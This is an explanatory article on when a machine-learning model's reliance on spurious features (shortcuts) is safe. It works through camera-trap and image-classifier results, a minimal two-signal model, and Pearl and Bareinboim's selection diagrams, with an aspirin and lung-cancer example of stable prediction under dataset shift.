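# When a model's reliance on spurious features is safe to leave in place

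## What a spurious feature is, and three meanings of "safe"

In supervised machine learning, a program called a model learns to predict an outcome from examples. Each example consists of a set of inputs, called features, and the correct answer, called the label. The features might be the pixels of a photograph, the entries in a patient's record or the rainfall at a site. The corresponding labels might be a species, a diagnosis or whether a bird nests there. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and does not distinguish inputs that cause the outcome from inputs that merely occur alongside it. A spurious feature is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but does not cause it. A spurious feature that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut.

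Shortcuts deserve much of their bad reputation, but some keep working for as long as anyone uses the model, and removing them can make its predictions worse. To decide whether a given shortcut can stay, we first need to define a few terms.

### Animals and their backgrounds

Most photographs of cows show grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" very well, even though it doesn't make an animal a cow. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-recognition service pictures of cows in different places. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top answers included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

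Beery and her co-authors then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion. Each camera records the same scenery thousands of times, so a classifier can easily learn to associate a particular rock with bobcats. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. It got 19% of images wrong at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high. The scenery is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap; lighting and camera angle also differ between sites. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, describes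 a similar result from Schneider and colleagues, whose best model's accuracy on Parks Canada images fell from 95.6% at the training sites to 68.7% at unseen ones.

Each camera site is an environment, meaning a setting that generates data. A hospital, a region or a year can also be an environment. A shift is a difference between the distributions of the training and deployment data. A predictor's risk is its average error in a given environment, which for a classifier is the share of cases it gets wrong. If f is the classifier, X the features and Y the label, the risk in environment e is the probability, in e, that f(X) differs from Y. The camera-trap classifier had a risk of 0.19 at its training sites and 0.41 elsewhere. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, searches for the predictor with the lowest average error over all the training examples pooled together. Because the examples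 are pooled, a feature that works very well at four sites and badly at a fifth can still lower the average error.

The environment at a single location can also change over time. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, collected image streams from 546 camera traps and divided each into intervals of a month or more. Without any local training, BioCLIP 2, a general-purpose model for recognising organisms, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of the traps and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. In a trial on 20 traps, a simple form of retraining on everything each camera had recorded so far cut average accuracy on the next interval from 75.8% to 53.2%. This was partly because rare species had very few pictures, and partly because backgrounds and animal populations had changed since the training images were taken.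 A more careful method raised the average to 82.2%.

Much larger training sets have not made the background effect go away. CLIP and SigLIP 2 are models trained on huge collections of captioned images to match pictures with words. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested both on Waterbirds, a benchmark that pastes birds onto land and water backgrounds. With no further training, the models separated waterbirds from landbirds with average accuracies of 74.5% and 72.4%. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, their accuracy was about 51%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

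It is less clear how much this matters for everyday pictures. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 different settings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average. The drop was very small for a few classes and more than 50 points for others. But the paper also identified which part of each picture had led to CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The background accounted for 9% of the mistakes, while confusion between look-alikes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, accounted for 47%. These percentages cover only mistakes, so they leave out the right answers that the background helped to produce, such as a water ouzel that CLIP identified mostly from the water around it.

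Cues other than backgrounds can also mislead a model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes 124 kinds of misleading correlation gathered from GPT-4o's errors. One is the link between umbrellas and rain, which misleads a model when the day is visibly sunny. The best of 15 models, all since superseded, answered 51% of questions correctly on artificial pictures that contained such a cue, compared with 82% on ordinary pictures. Still, an umbrella is decent evidence of rain, and someone who had to guess the weather from a street scene would be right to consider it.

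### Causes, parents and descendants

A causal diagram helps explain the phrase "without being a cause". It shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. In the formal version, which *cc-Shapley* (2026) sets out following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, each variable depends on its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it, and the arrows never form a cycle. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. A causal parent of the outcome is a variable with an arrow into the outcome.

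Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, draw such a diagram for the bird example. They suppose that a bird's characteristics, its appearance and abilities, determine both whether it counts as a waterbird and where it spends its time, so arrows run from the characteristics to the label and to the surroundings in the photograph. No arrow joins the surroundings to the label. The two are correlated only because they share a cause, so painting out the water would not change the correct label.

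A spurious feature can also be an effect of the outcome. Influenza causes fever, so fever predicts influenza without causing it. Data collection can also create a spurious correlation. If every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label perfectly within that collection. Steinmann and colleagues call this kind of correlation sampling-induced, and they call a correlation that already holds in the world, like the one between ducks and water, world-induced. The distinction gives a rough first guess at how long a correlation will last. Ducks will still like water next year, while new waterbird pictures may not carry the signature. But world-induced correlations have exceptions too, since many ducks are found on lawns.

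Some spurious features are useful because they are proxies, meaning they carry information about something unmeasured that matters to the outcome. For example, the vegetation behind a blurred animal is a clue to the local climate, and so to which species could be there.

A causal-only predictor uses only the outcome's observed causal parents in the causal diagram. An all-features predictor comes from ordinary training on every available feature, causal or not. Comparing the two across environments also requires knowing which mechanisms may change. A selection diagram marks these mechanisms by adding square selection nodes to the causal diagram.

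### A word without an agreed meaning

The causal definition of "spurious" is the traditional one in statistics, but it is rare in machine learning. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) sorted 287 papers by how they used the word, placing some in more than one category. In 44% a correlation was spurious because it failed to generalise to new data, in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% because relying on it could do social or ethical harm, and in 18% because a human would not use it. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition.

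A feature is often spurious under every heading. Bell and Wang discuss a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to rely on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image, because its position differed slightly between hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, it misleads the model at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone. But a feature that is irrelevant by any human standard and still keeps predicting well is spurious under some headings and not others.

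Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a spurious feature. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious feature can correlate perfectly with the label. They instead call a feature spurious if it lies outside the set relevant to solving the task in the intended way. On their account, the water behind a duck is spurious when the task is to classify birds by build, but relevant when the task is to classify them by habitat.

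Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. They find three definitions in use: features that work on data like the training data but fail under distribution shift, features whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and features that an adversary can disrupt with small changes to the input. Their own definition compares two features on pairs of examples where the features conflict. The shortcut is the one the model mistakenly relies on more, so a feature has to be misleading to count as a shortcut.

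That last choice makes sense for a theory of how errors arise, but it would not work here. If a shortcut must fail under shift, or must mislead, then no shortcut can be safe and there is nothing left to investigate. The causal definition leaves open whether a shortcut is safe, which is the main reason to adopt it. Its drawback is that someone has to know, or be willing to assume, what causes what, and the data alone seldom reveal that. It also groups fever with the photographer's signature, although doctors are right to use fever. That grouping is appropriate, since the interesting problem is to find out what separates the two.

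### Stable, harmless, tolerable

"Safe" is as ambiguous as "spurious". Someone who calls a shortcut safe may mean that it is stable. A prediction rule is stable if its relation to the outcome is the same in every environment considered. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds under every conceivable change of distribution, so a claim of stability means little until someone lists the environments it covers.

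By a more practical standard, a shortcut is harmless if a model that uses it has no more error in deployment than a new model trained without the feature. Deleting the feature from a model that already depends on it is a different and much harsher comparison.

An engineer with a specification to meet may tolerate a shortcut if error stays under a set limit in every deployment considered possible, regardless of stability or comparisons. This standard depends on the worst-case error, and someone has to choose the limit.

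Bell and Wang give an example of a stable spurious feature. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Damming a bay would not darken the night, so the correlation is spurious in the strict sense. A model that predicted tides from moonlight would still do reasonably well, and would continue to do so.

A stable spurious feature can still be harmful, because neural networks do not always rely on the best feature they have. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial data with a core feature that pointed to the right class 90% of the time and a less predictive shortcut, then made the shortcut more available by scaling up its signal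 in the input. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on the shortcut much more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models showed little of this excess reliance. The excess also appeared with images when the shortcut was an object that covered more pixels, which may be why networks often rely on large backgrounds rather than small animals.

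Hermann and colleagues measured reliance but did not compare deployment error with and without the shortcut. In the extreme case, a network that followed only the 85% feature when a 90% feature was available would err 15% of the time instead of 10%, in every environment.

### A model with two features

The more common worry runs the other way: the shortcut was the better guide in training, and then something changed. Hongmin Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, reduces this to a case small enough to solve exactly. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", and Li's "families" are environments.)

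The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model receives two signals, each also +1 or −1. The invariant signal Z agrees with the label with probability (1+γ)/2, and γ is the same in every environment. The shortcut signal S agrees with the label with probability (1+ρ)/2, and ρ may differ between environments. For example, Z could be the shape of the animal in a grainy picture, and S could be the scenery. Both γ and ρ are correlations with the label. A signal with correlation 1 is always right, one with correlation 0 is right half the time, and one with correlation −1 is always wrong. Predicting Y = Z gives an error rate of (1−γ)/2, and predicting Y = S gives (1−ρ)/2.

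The classifier's prediction is the sign of aZ + bS. Logistic regression fits the weights a and b, penalising wrong answers and, less heavily, right answers given with low confidence. A "ridge" penalty on large weights keeps a and b finite.

Li's first theorem covers the case where Z is perfect (γ = 1), so the classifier could ignore S and never make a mistake. Training still gives S some weight if ρ in training is positive but below 1, because the two signals agree more often than not and the classifier can be more confident when they do. The theorem shows that b ends up above zero but below a, so the classifier follows Z whenever the two signals disagree. It therefore makes no errors in any environment, even one where S is usually wrong, though it is less confident there. Someone inspecting the weights would find a shortcut, but the shortcut causes no mistakes.

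The second theorem lets Z be noisy. If ρ in training exceeds γ, then b exceeds a, and the classifier outputs S on every input. The choice between Z and S matters only when they disagree. In those cases exactly one of them is right, and in the training data that is more often S. The proof rewrites the training objective in terms of a + b and a − b, which splits it into two single-variable problems. The slope of the a − b problem at zero is (ρ − γ)/4, so the best value of a − b is negative exactly when ρ is greater than γ. As ρ rises past γ, the classifier switches abruptly from following Z on every input to following S on every input.

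That argument does not depend on deployment. In deployment, the trained classifier's error minus the invariant rule's error is (γ − ρ)/2, where ρ now takes its deployment value. The shortcut does harm only if ρ is below γ in deployment. If ρ is below zero, the classifier does worse than random guessing.

In Li's worked case, γ is 0.55 and ρ is 0.80 in training. The invariant rule is wrong 22.5% of the time everywhere, but the shortcut rule is wrong only 10% of the time in training, so the model learns the shortcut. The table shows the results for several values of ρ in deployment. It uses an arbitrary error limit of 30% for "tolerable" and assumes that the ρ in each row is the worst that could occur.

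| ρ in deployment | Error of the shortcut rule | Stable? | Harmless? | Tolerable at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10% | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.70 | 15% | no | yes | yes |
| 0.50 | 25% | no | no | yes |
| −0.30 | 65% | no | no | no |

At 0.70 the shortcut has weakened, so it is no longer stable, and error has risen by half. Yet the classifier still beats the invariant rule by 7.5 points, so removing the shortcut because it is unstable would increase error. At 0.50 the shortcut does slight harm, which a user with a 30% error limit could tolerate. If the application allowed only 12% error, the shortcut at 0.70 would be intolerable even though it is harmless. Removing it would not help, because the invariant rule is even further from the limit. The sensible response would be to find better features or not to deploy the classifier.

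Li also simulated this case with training samples of 20 to 600 examples, keeping the training distribution fixed and varying only the deployment environment. With ρ at 0.70, the trained classifier's error stayed below the invariant rule's. With ρ at −0.30, its error moved towards the predicted failure. Even with only 600 examples, a learner that picks whichever of the two rules has the lower training error has at least a 99% chance of picking the shortcut, according to Li's bound.

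The same classifier, trained on the same data, therefore has 15% error in one place and 65% in another. More data from the training environments would not distinguish the two places. Ordinary training also makes no use of warning signs within those environments, because in this model the classifier depends only on the average ρ. Two equally weighted training sites with ρ at 0.95 and 0.65 yield the same classifier as two sites with ρ at 0.80, although the shortcut is visibly unstable across the first pair.

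Li generates both signals from the label, so in a causal diagram the arrows run from Y to Z and from Y to S. Neither Z nor S causes the outcome, so by the causal definition Z is also a spurious feature, though it happens to be a stable one. Z is treated differently from S because γ never changes, and a descendant of the outcome can be stable in this way just as a parent can.

The model is binary, and given the label its two signals err independently of each other. This independence hardly matters with only two signals, because when they disagree exactly one is right whether or not their errors are linked. The number of signals matters much more. Suppose there is a second invariant signal, right 77.5% of the time like Z and independent of the other two given the label. The best rule in training is now a majority vote among the three, with an error just under 9%. If ρ then falls to −0.30, the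 error rises to about 28%, far below the 65% reached with two signals. Without the shortcut, a rule using the two invariant signals would have to guess whenever they disagreed, and would err 22.5% of the time. Because the shortcut now only breaks ties, it stays harmless until ρ drops below zero, whereas with two signals it became harmful below 0.55.

That improvement depends on the second invariant signal erring independently of Z. If the two always erred together, the second would add nothing, and the figure would return to 65%. A photograph contains many cues, most of them matters of degree, and many fail together, as in fog. How far a shortcut can weaken before it does harm therefore depends partly on how much the invariant cues duplicate one another.

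## Testing a proxy with a selection diagram

In Li's two-signal model, more data from the training environments would not have shown whether the shortcut would fail in deployment. It would have helped to know how the data were produced, including whether the link between the animals and their scenery, or anything else, could change. Pearl and Bareinboim devised a notation for this kind of knowledge, the selection diagram, in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), and developed the rules for reasoning with it in *External Validity* (2014). Both papers are about transportability, the question of when a finding from one population holds in another and how to adjust it when it does not hold as it stands.

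### What a square means, and what a missing square means

A selection diagram starts from a causal diagram that both populations share. Each variable in it has a mechanism that determines its value from its parents and from background factors outside the diagram. The analyst then adds selection nodes, drawn as squares, each with an arrow into a variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. For the camera traps, a square would point at the scenery, since each site has its own rocks and trees. The square means only that the mechanism could differ, by any amount and in any direction.

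Leaving a square off a variable is a bolder claim than adding one, because it assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. Every conclusion about transfer rests on such assumptions. If every variable has a square, the populations may have nothing in common, and no finding can be transferred from one to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers usually list threats to generalisation and seldom state the conditions under which a result would carry over. Listing threats looks more prudent because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

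A square marks a difference in a variable's mechanism, which is not the same as a difference in its frequency. If people smoke more in one city than in another, more of them will get lung cancer, but the square belongs on smoking. Cancer needs its own square only if people with the same smoking habits get it at different rates in the two cities.

### Tracing the paths

A difference between populations makes a prediction unreliable if it is still associated with the outcome after accounting for the features the predictor uses. We can check for this with d-separation, a method for reading independence off a diagram by tracing the paths between variables. A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and information can travel along it unless a variable in the middle blocks it.

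Whether a middle variable blocks the path depends on the arrows around it and on whether its value is known. In the chain "smoking → tar in the lungs → cancer", knowing whether a person smokes helps predict cancer along this path only until someone measures the tar. The same holds for a fork, such as "stained fingers ← smoking → cancer", where knowing whether a person smokes blocks the path between stained fingers and cancer.

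By contrast, a collider, a variable where two arrows meet, blocks the path by default, and learning its value or that of one of its descendants opens the path. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. If a witness reports that at least one coin came up tails, anyone who sees heads on the first coin knows the second shows tails.

Two variables are independent given what is known if every path between them has a blocking variable. If even one path is open, the diagram doesn't guarantee independence, and the two will usually be related.

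### Moving an effect between two cities

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example concerns the effect of a treatment. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York City, where people are older on average. Age influences the outcome, and the only square in the diagram points at age. Knowing a person's age therefore blocks the path from the square to the outcome, so within each age group the trial's result holds in both cities. To get the overall result for New York, the researchers average the age-specific results using New York's ages:

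P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over the age groups z

The asterisk marks quantities that belong to New York. The expression do(x) means that an experimenter assigns treatment x, rather than people choosing it themselves. Suppose the treatment cures 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, and that 70% of Los Angeles is younger but only 40% of New York. The cure rate is then 71% in Los Angeles and 62% in New York, and the New York rate can be calculated without a second trial.

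In the next, harder version of the example, the researchers have only a proxy for age. Neither study recorded age, but both recorded language proficiency, which is correlated with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. Proficiency differs between the two cities. One explanation is that their residents have the same ages but New Yorkers learn the language younger. In that case, the square and age both have arrows pointing to proficiency, which makes it a collider. As long as the researchers ignore proficiency, the collider blocks the path from the square to the outcome, and the overall Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, which Pearl and Bareinboim call direct transportability. If the researchers compare people at the same level of proficiency, they open the path. A New Yorker at a given level tends to be younger than a Los Angeles resident at that level, and so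 responds differently to the treatment.

The other explanation is that New Yorkers really are older. In that case, the square points to age, the Los Angeles result no longer applies directly, and adjusting for proficiency corrects for age only to the extent that proficiency tracks it. The recorded variables fit both explanations equally well, so choosing whether to ignore the proxy or use it requires knowing how the difference arose.

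### From effects to predictions

Most machine-learning models predict what will be observed rather than estimate the effect of an intervention, and the two tasks can transfer under different conditions. Suppose a diagram has a single square, pointing at a treatment, because doctors in the second city prescribe it to different people. The analyst can ignore the square when estimating the treatment's effect, since randomisation cuts every arrow into the treatment. But a prediction of illness based on whether a patient takes the treatment depends on who gets it. A prediction can also transfer where there is no effect to estimate, as with tides and moonlight.

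For predictions, the test is as follows. A feature set Z is stable if the outcome Y is independent of every selection node S once Z is known:

P(Y | Z) = P(Y | Z, S)

The analyst traces every path from each square to the outcome and checks that it is blocked given all the features the predictor uses. In Li's model, where both signals are effects of the label, a square points at the scenery. A predictor that uses the scenery fails because it opens the collider there, while one that uses only the animal's shape passes. Fever passes as a sign of influenza if the disease produces fever in the same way everywhere, but the photographer's signature fails if someone else might take the pictures.

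Fever passes only if influenza is equally common everywhere, but influenza is rarer in summer. A change in the base rate adds a square that points directly to the outcome. No variable lies between them to block it, so no feature set can pass. If no square points to the outcome and the features include all of its causal parents, the causal-only predictor always passes, but it is of little help in diagnosis. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, point out that a doctor usually reasons from symptoms, which are effects of the disease.

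Stability also doesn't guarantee the same error rate in a new place, because the new place may have more of the cases that were always difficult.

When no useful feature set passes, an analyst who can collect some data in the new environment may be able to repair the predictor one part at a time. Suppose age influences smoking, smoking influences a disease, and both age and the disease influence coughing. The only square points at smoking, because people of the same age smoke more in one city than in the other. Pearl and Bareinboim show that, in a diagram of this shape, researchers can rebuild a classifier that detects the disease from coughing without recording coughs or diagnoses in the new city. They only need to survey how smoking varies with age there, because everything else carries over from the old study.

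### Aspirin and lung cancer

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) wanted predictors that need no data from the new environment. In their main example, a model diagnoses lung cancer (T) from whether the patient has chest pain (C) and takes aspirin (A). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, so doctors often prescribe aspirin to smokers. The hospital's records do not include smoking. The diagram's arrows are therefore K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so the diagram also has a square S pointing at A.

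Aspirin is therefore a spurious feature, and a proxy for smoking.

Two paths connect the prescribing policy to cancer. The first is S → A ← K → T, with a collider at aspirin. The second is S → A → C ← T, with a collider at chest pain. If the model uses neither feature, both paths stay closed and the prediction is stable. If it uses aspirin, the first path opens, because a prescription is evidence that the patient smokes, and the strength of that evidence depends on the hospital. If it uses chest pain alone, both paths open, because pain is the collider on the second path and a descendant of the collider on the first. Using both features leaves the first path open. The only stable feature set is therefore the empty one, and a model without features can only give every patient the average cancer rate. The causal-only predictor does the same, because smoking, the only cause of cancer in the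 diagram, was not recorded.

Recording smoking would solve the problem, because in a model that uses smoking, aspirin and pain, smoking blocks the first path and aspirin blocks the second. Aspirin is necessary in this model, since using only smoking and pain would leave the second path open. Whether a feature is safe depends on which other features the model uses, and removing a suspicious one can make the model less stable.

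When nobody can record smoking, Subbaswamy and colleagues propose what they call the surgery estimator. It treats each patient's aspirin use as though someone had simply assigned it, which in the diagram means deleting the arrows into A. The prescription then carries no hint about smoking, but it still affects how to interpret the pain. The estimator is

P(T) P(C | T, A), normalised

where "normalised" means dividing by the sum of the same expression over cancer and no cancer, so that the two probabilities add up to 1. The ordinary model contains one more factor, P(A | T), the rate at which people with and without cancer take aspirin. That factor is where the prescribing policy enters.

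In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients have cancer. Among patients on aspirin, chest pain affects 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without. At the training hospital, 60% of cancer patients take aspirin, as do 20% of the others. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the ordinary model compares 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.024 for cancer with 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.009 for no cancer, which gives a 73% probability of cancer. The surgery estimator leaves out the aspirin rates and compares 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 with 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which gives 47%. The ordinary model's answer is correct at the training hospital, while the surgery estimator's is correct at a hospital that gives out aspirin regardless of cancer risk.

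The surgery estimator still uses aspirin. Suppose that among patients who don't take it, chest pain occurs in 70% of those with cancer and 20% of those without cancer. The estimator then gives a patient who has pain and doesn't take aspirin a 28% probability of cancer, compared with 47% for a patient who has pain despite taking it.

We can use these figures to compare predictors across whole hospitals. The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), so lower is better. All four predictors were trained on data from the training hospital and stay fixed afterward.

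| Share taking aspirin: cancer patients / others | Pain and aspirin, ordinary model | Pain only | Surgery estimator | No features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% (training hospital) | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| 30% / 30% | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.090 |
| 20% / 60% | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.090 |

The ordinary model is the best of the four at the training hospital and the worst at a hospital that withholds aspirin from likely smokers. Judged against a model trained without aspirin, the shortcut is harmless in the first row and harmful in the other two. The surgery estimator barely changes from row to row and beats the empty feature set every time. The pain-only model does about as well as the surgery estimator, although it fails the stability test. Its path to the prescribing policy is open, but the dependence along that path is weak with these numbers. Failing the test shows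 that a predictor may change between hospitals, but not whether the change would matter.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their estimator is the best predictor among those that are stable and need no adjustment. They also prove that it has the lowest worst-case error of any predictor if it reduces to an ordinary prediction from a stable feature set, or if its output does not depend on the variable that shifts. The aspirin estimator meets neither condition, since its output changes with aspirin use. Only the first guarantee therefore applies, and an unstable predictor could have a lower worst-case error.

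The estimator also relies on the squares that the diagram leaves out. It assumes that P(T) is the same everywhere, which would be false at a specialist chest clinic. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle a changing cancer rate by dropping P(T) as well and normalising P(C | T, A) alone. For the patient on aspirin with chest pain, that gives 89%, which would be right if half of all patients had cancer. This estimate is stable across hospitals but far too high for an ordinary one. Using the new clinic's own cancer rate would give a much better estimate. If 30% of its patients have cancer, replacing 0.1 with 0.3 gives 77%, which is correct as long as the clinic prescribes aspirin without regard to cancer risk.

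Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data with the same diagram. They ran the simulation 500 times, each time with 100 test environments in which the link between smoking and aspirin ranged far beyond its training values. Ordinary regression's error grew quickly with distance from the training environments, while the surgery estimator's error stayed nearly constant. Ordinary regression was more accurate close to the training environments.

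Their test on real data was less decisive. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, holding out one season at a time in each of two years, and used a diagram they had drawn themselves as a hypothesis. The surgery estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of the eight trials. Anchor regression, which assumes shifts of limited size, had the lowest error or tied for it in the other five. The original figures are more mixed than the account by Ploddi and colleagues, who credit the surgery estimator with consistently beating ordinary regression when the seasons were most volatile. Ordinary regression had its largest error, 47.7, in the third season of the second year, but the surgery estimator's error in that trial was higher, at 54.8.

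### Shortcuts as paths that break

A diagram can also be used to define a shortcut. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) sorts features by the open paths that connect them to the outcome. An irrelevant feature, such as the number of ribs in a chest X-ray when the task is to detect COVID-19, has no open paths to the outcome. A non-shortcut feature is connected to the outcome only through open paths that are the same in training and deployment. A shortcut feature has at least one open path that differs between the two.

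In their example, a model is trained on X-rays from four hospitals and then used in a fifth. Cloudy patches in the lungs are a non-shortcut feature, because the infection produces them regardless of which hospital takes the X-ray. A watermark on the image is a shortcut feature. Infected patients were more likely to be at some of the four hospitals than at others, and each hospital stamped its own mark, so the path runs from infection through the choice of hospital to the watermark. This path breaks at the fifth hospital because it uses a different mark or none.

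This is a narrower use of "shortcut" than the one adopted here, which would also include the cloudy patches. Bellamy and colleagues add that the arrows can run in any direction. A shortcut feature may be an effect of the outcome, share a cause with it, or cause it in the training environment but not in deployment. Even a causal parent of the outcome can therefore be unreliable in a new environment.

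They advise identifying the shortcut features and removing them before training, for instance by cropping out the watermarks. This works for watermarks but is much harder in another case they mention, where X-ray scanners from different manufacturers leave slightly different traces in the image that are invisible to people. Sorting features one at a time can also discard useful information. In the aspirin example, aspirin has a breakable path to cancer, and so does chest pain, by way of aspirin. Removing both leaves the model with nothing to predict from, although the surgery estimator can still extract some predictive information from them.

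Bellamy and colleagues call their scheme informal because they do not specify how similar a path must be in two settings to count as the same. They insist that data cannot sort the features, because a flexible model will pick up both the cloudy patches and the watermark. Telling the two apart requires causal knowledge.

### Letting the training environments decide

Several methods try to do without that knowledge by comparing environments. If a relationship differs between the hospitals that supplied the training data, it will probably differ at a new hospital too.

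Invariant causal prediction applies this idea to subsets of features. It tests whether each subset has the same relation to the outcome in every training environment, and keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes. Related subset tests instead choose the passing subset that predicts best. Invariant risk minimisation suits images and other inputs for which nobody has a list of meaningful features. It trains a network to transform the input so that the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. A relationship that varies between environments would require a different classifier in each, so the training discourages the network from using it.

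For Li's model, an invariance test with enough data would reject the scenery if its correlation with the label were 0.95 at one training site and 0.65 at the other, which ordinary training does not do. If the correlation is 0.80 at both sites, the scenery passes the test, and the predictor then performs as badly in a deployment where the correlation is −0.30 as it would have without the test. The test can detect only instabilities that appear in the training environments, so ten hospitals that follow the same national guideline on aspirin count as one environment.

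A test can also miss an instability that is present in the data. In the simulations of Subbaswamy and colleagues, a subset test had 1,000 examples from each of ten environments with different prescribing policies. The correct choice was to keep no features, but in 70% of the 500 runs the test kept all of them, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression. The surgery estimator used data from only one of the ten environments, but it had the correct diagram. This gave it an advantage that analysts don't have outside a simulation. Still, passing an invariance test is weak evidence of stability, because a test that finds no difference may lack the power to detect one. A test can also be too cautious and return no features when important causes are unmeasured.

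Less formal versions of the idea have had mixed results in medicine. Ploddi and colleagues describe a procedure by de Jong and others that selects features by how well they predict in groups of patients left out of the fitting, such as all the patients from one country. The resulting models were more stable, but their accuracy still varied between populations. A team led by Reps combined models from five American healthcare databases and tested the combination on a database not used to build it. The combination was better at ranking patients by risk, but its predicted probabilities were still badly off.

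### What the analyst has to know

Pearl and Bareinboim concede that drawing a selection diagram requires enough background knowledge to determine where two populations may differ, and that this is more demanding than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. Few people seem willing to try. Ploddi and colleagues searched the medical literature up to August 2023 and found only 18 papers on building clinical prediction models that carry over to new populations. They report that causal methods for building such models are rare in practice.

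Pearl and Bareinboim reply that an analyst who skips the diagram makes the same assumptions without stating them. Anyone who deploys the ordinary aspirin model at a new hospital is assuming that its doctors prescribe as the old ones did. Drawing the diagram makes that assumption explicit, so a doctor from the new hospital can dispute it. The reply is fair, but it does not make a wrong diagram safe. Omitting a square by mistake leads the analyst to trust a feature that will fail, while adding an unnecessary one leads the analyst to reject a useful feature. When experts disagree about a square, the analyst can run the test with and without it and see whether the conclusion about the feature changes. This is practical for a table of patient records with a dozen named columns. For a photograph, it works only for things a person can name, like scenery, and the scanner traces show that a model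 may be using something nobody has named.

Another criticism is that a selection diagram can rule out a transfer that common sense allows. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, argue that transport formulas like Pearl and Bareinboim's rest on a very strong condition. After adjustment for the measured variables, treated people must have the same outcomes in both populations, and so must untreated people. Medical researchers have traditionally required only that the size of the effect be the same. For example, the side effects of codeine may differ between Norway and Japan because variants of a gene involved in drug metabolism are more common in one country. To carry the effect across, it could be enough to account for that gene and ignore the other causes of health differences between the two populations.

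In *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Cinelli and Pearl (2020) respond with an example from Huitfeldt's work. Los Angeles runs a randomised trial of Russian roulette. Of those assigned to play, 17.5% die, compared with 1% of those assigned not to. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The task is to predict how many would die in New York if everyone there had to play. The simplest diagram has an arrow from Russian roulette to death and, because the cities' death rates differ, a square on death. Nothing can block that square, so the diagram doesn't allow the Los Angeles result to be transferred to New York. Yet the answer seems obvious, because the revolver works the same way in both cities and kills one in six of those who would otherwise have lived.

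Cinelli and Pearl obtain this answer by refining the diagram. They split the causes of death into poor health, which gets the square, and bad luck with the gun, which does not. They then add the fact that a person dies if either cause strikes, which arrows alone cannot express. From the Los Angeles figures, the chance that the game kills someone who would otherwise have survived is (17.5 − 1)/99, or one in six. For New York, this gives 5% plus a sixth of the remaining 95%, or 20.8%. Even without assuming that the game never saves anyone, their formulas confine the answer to between 16.8% and 20.8%.

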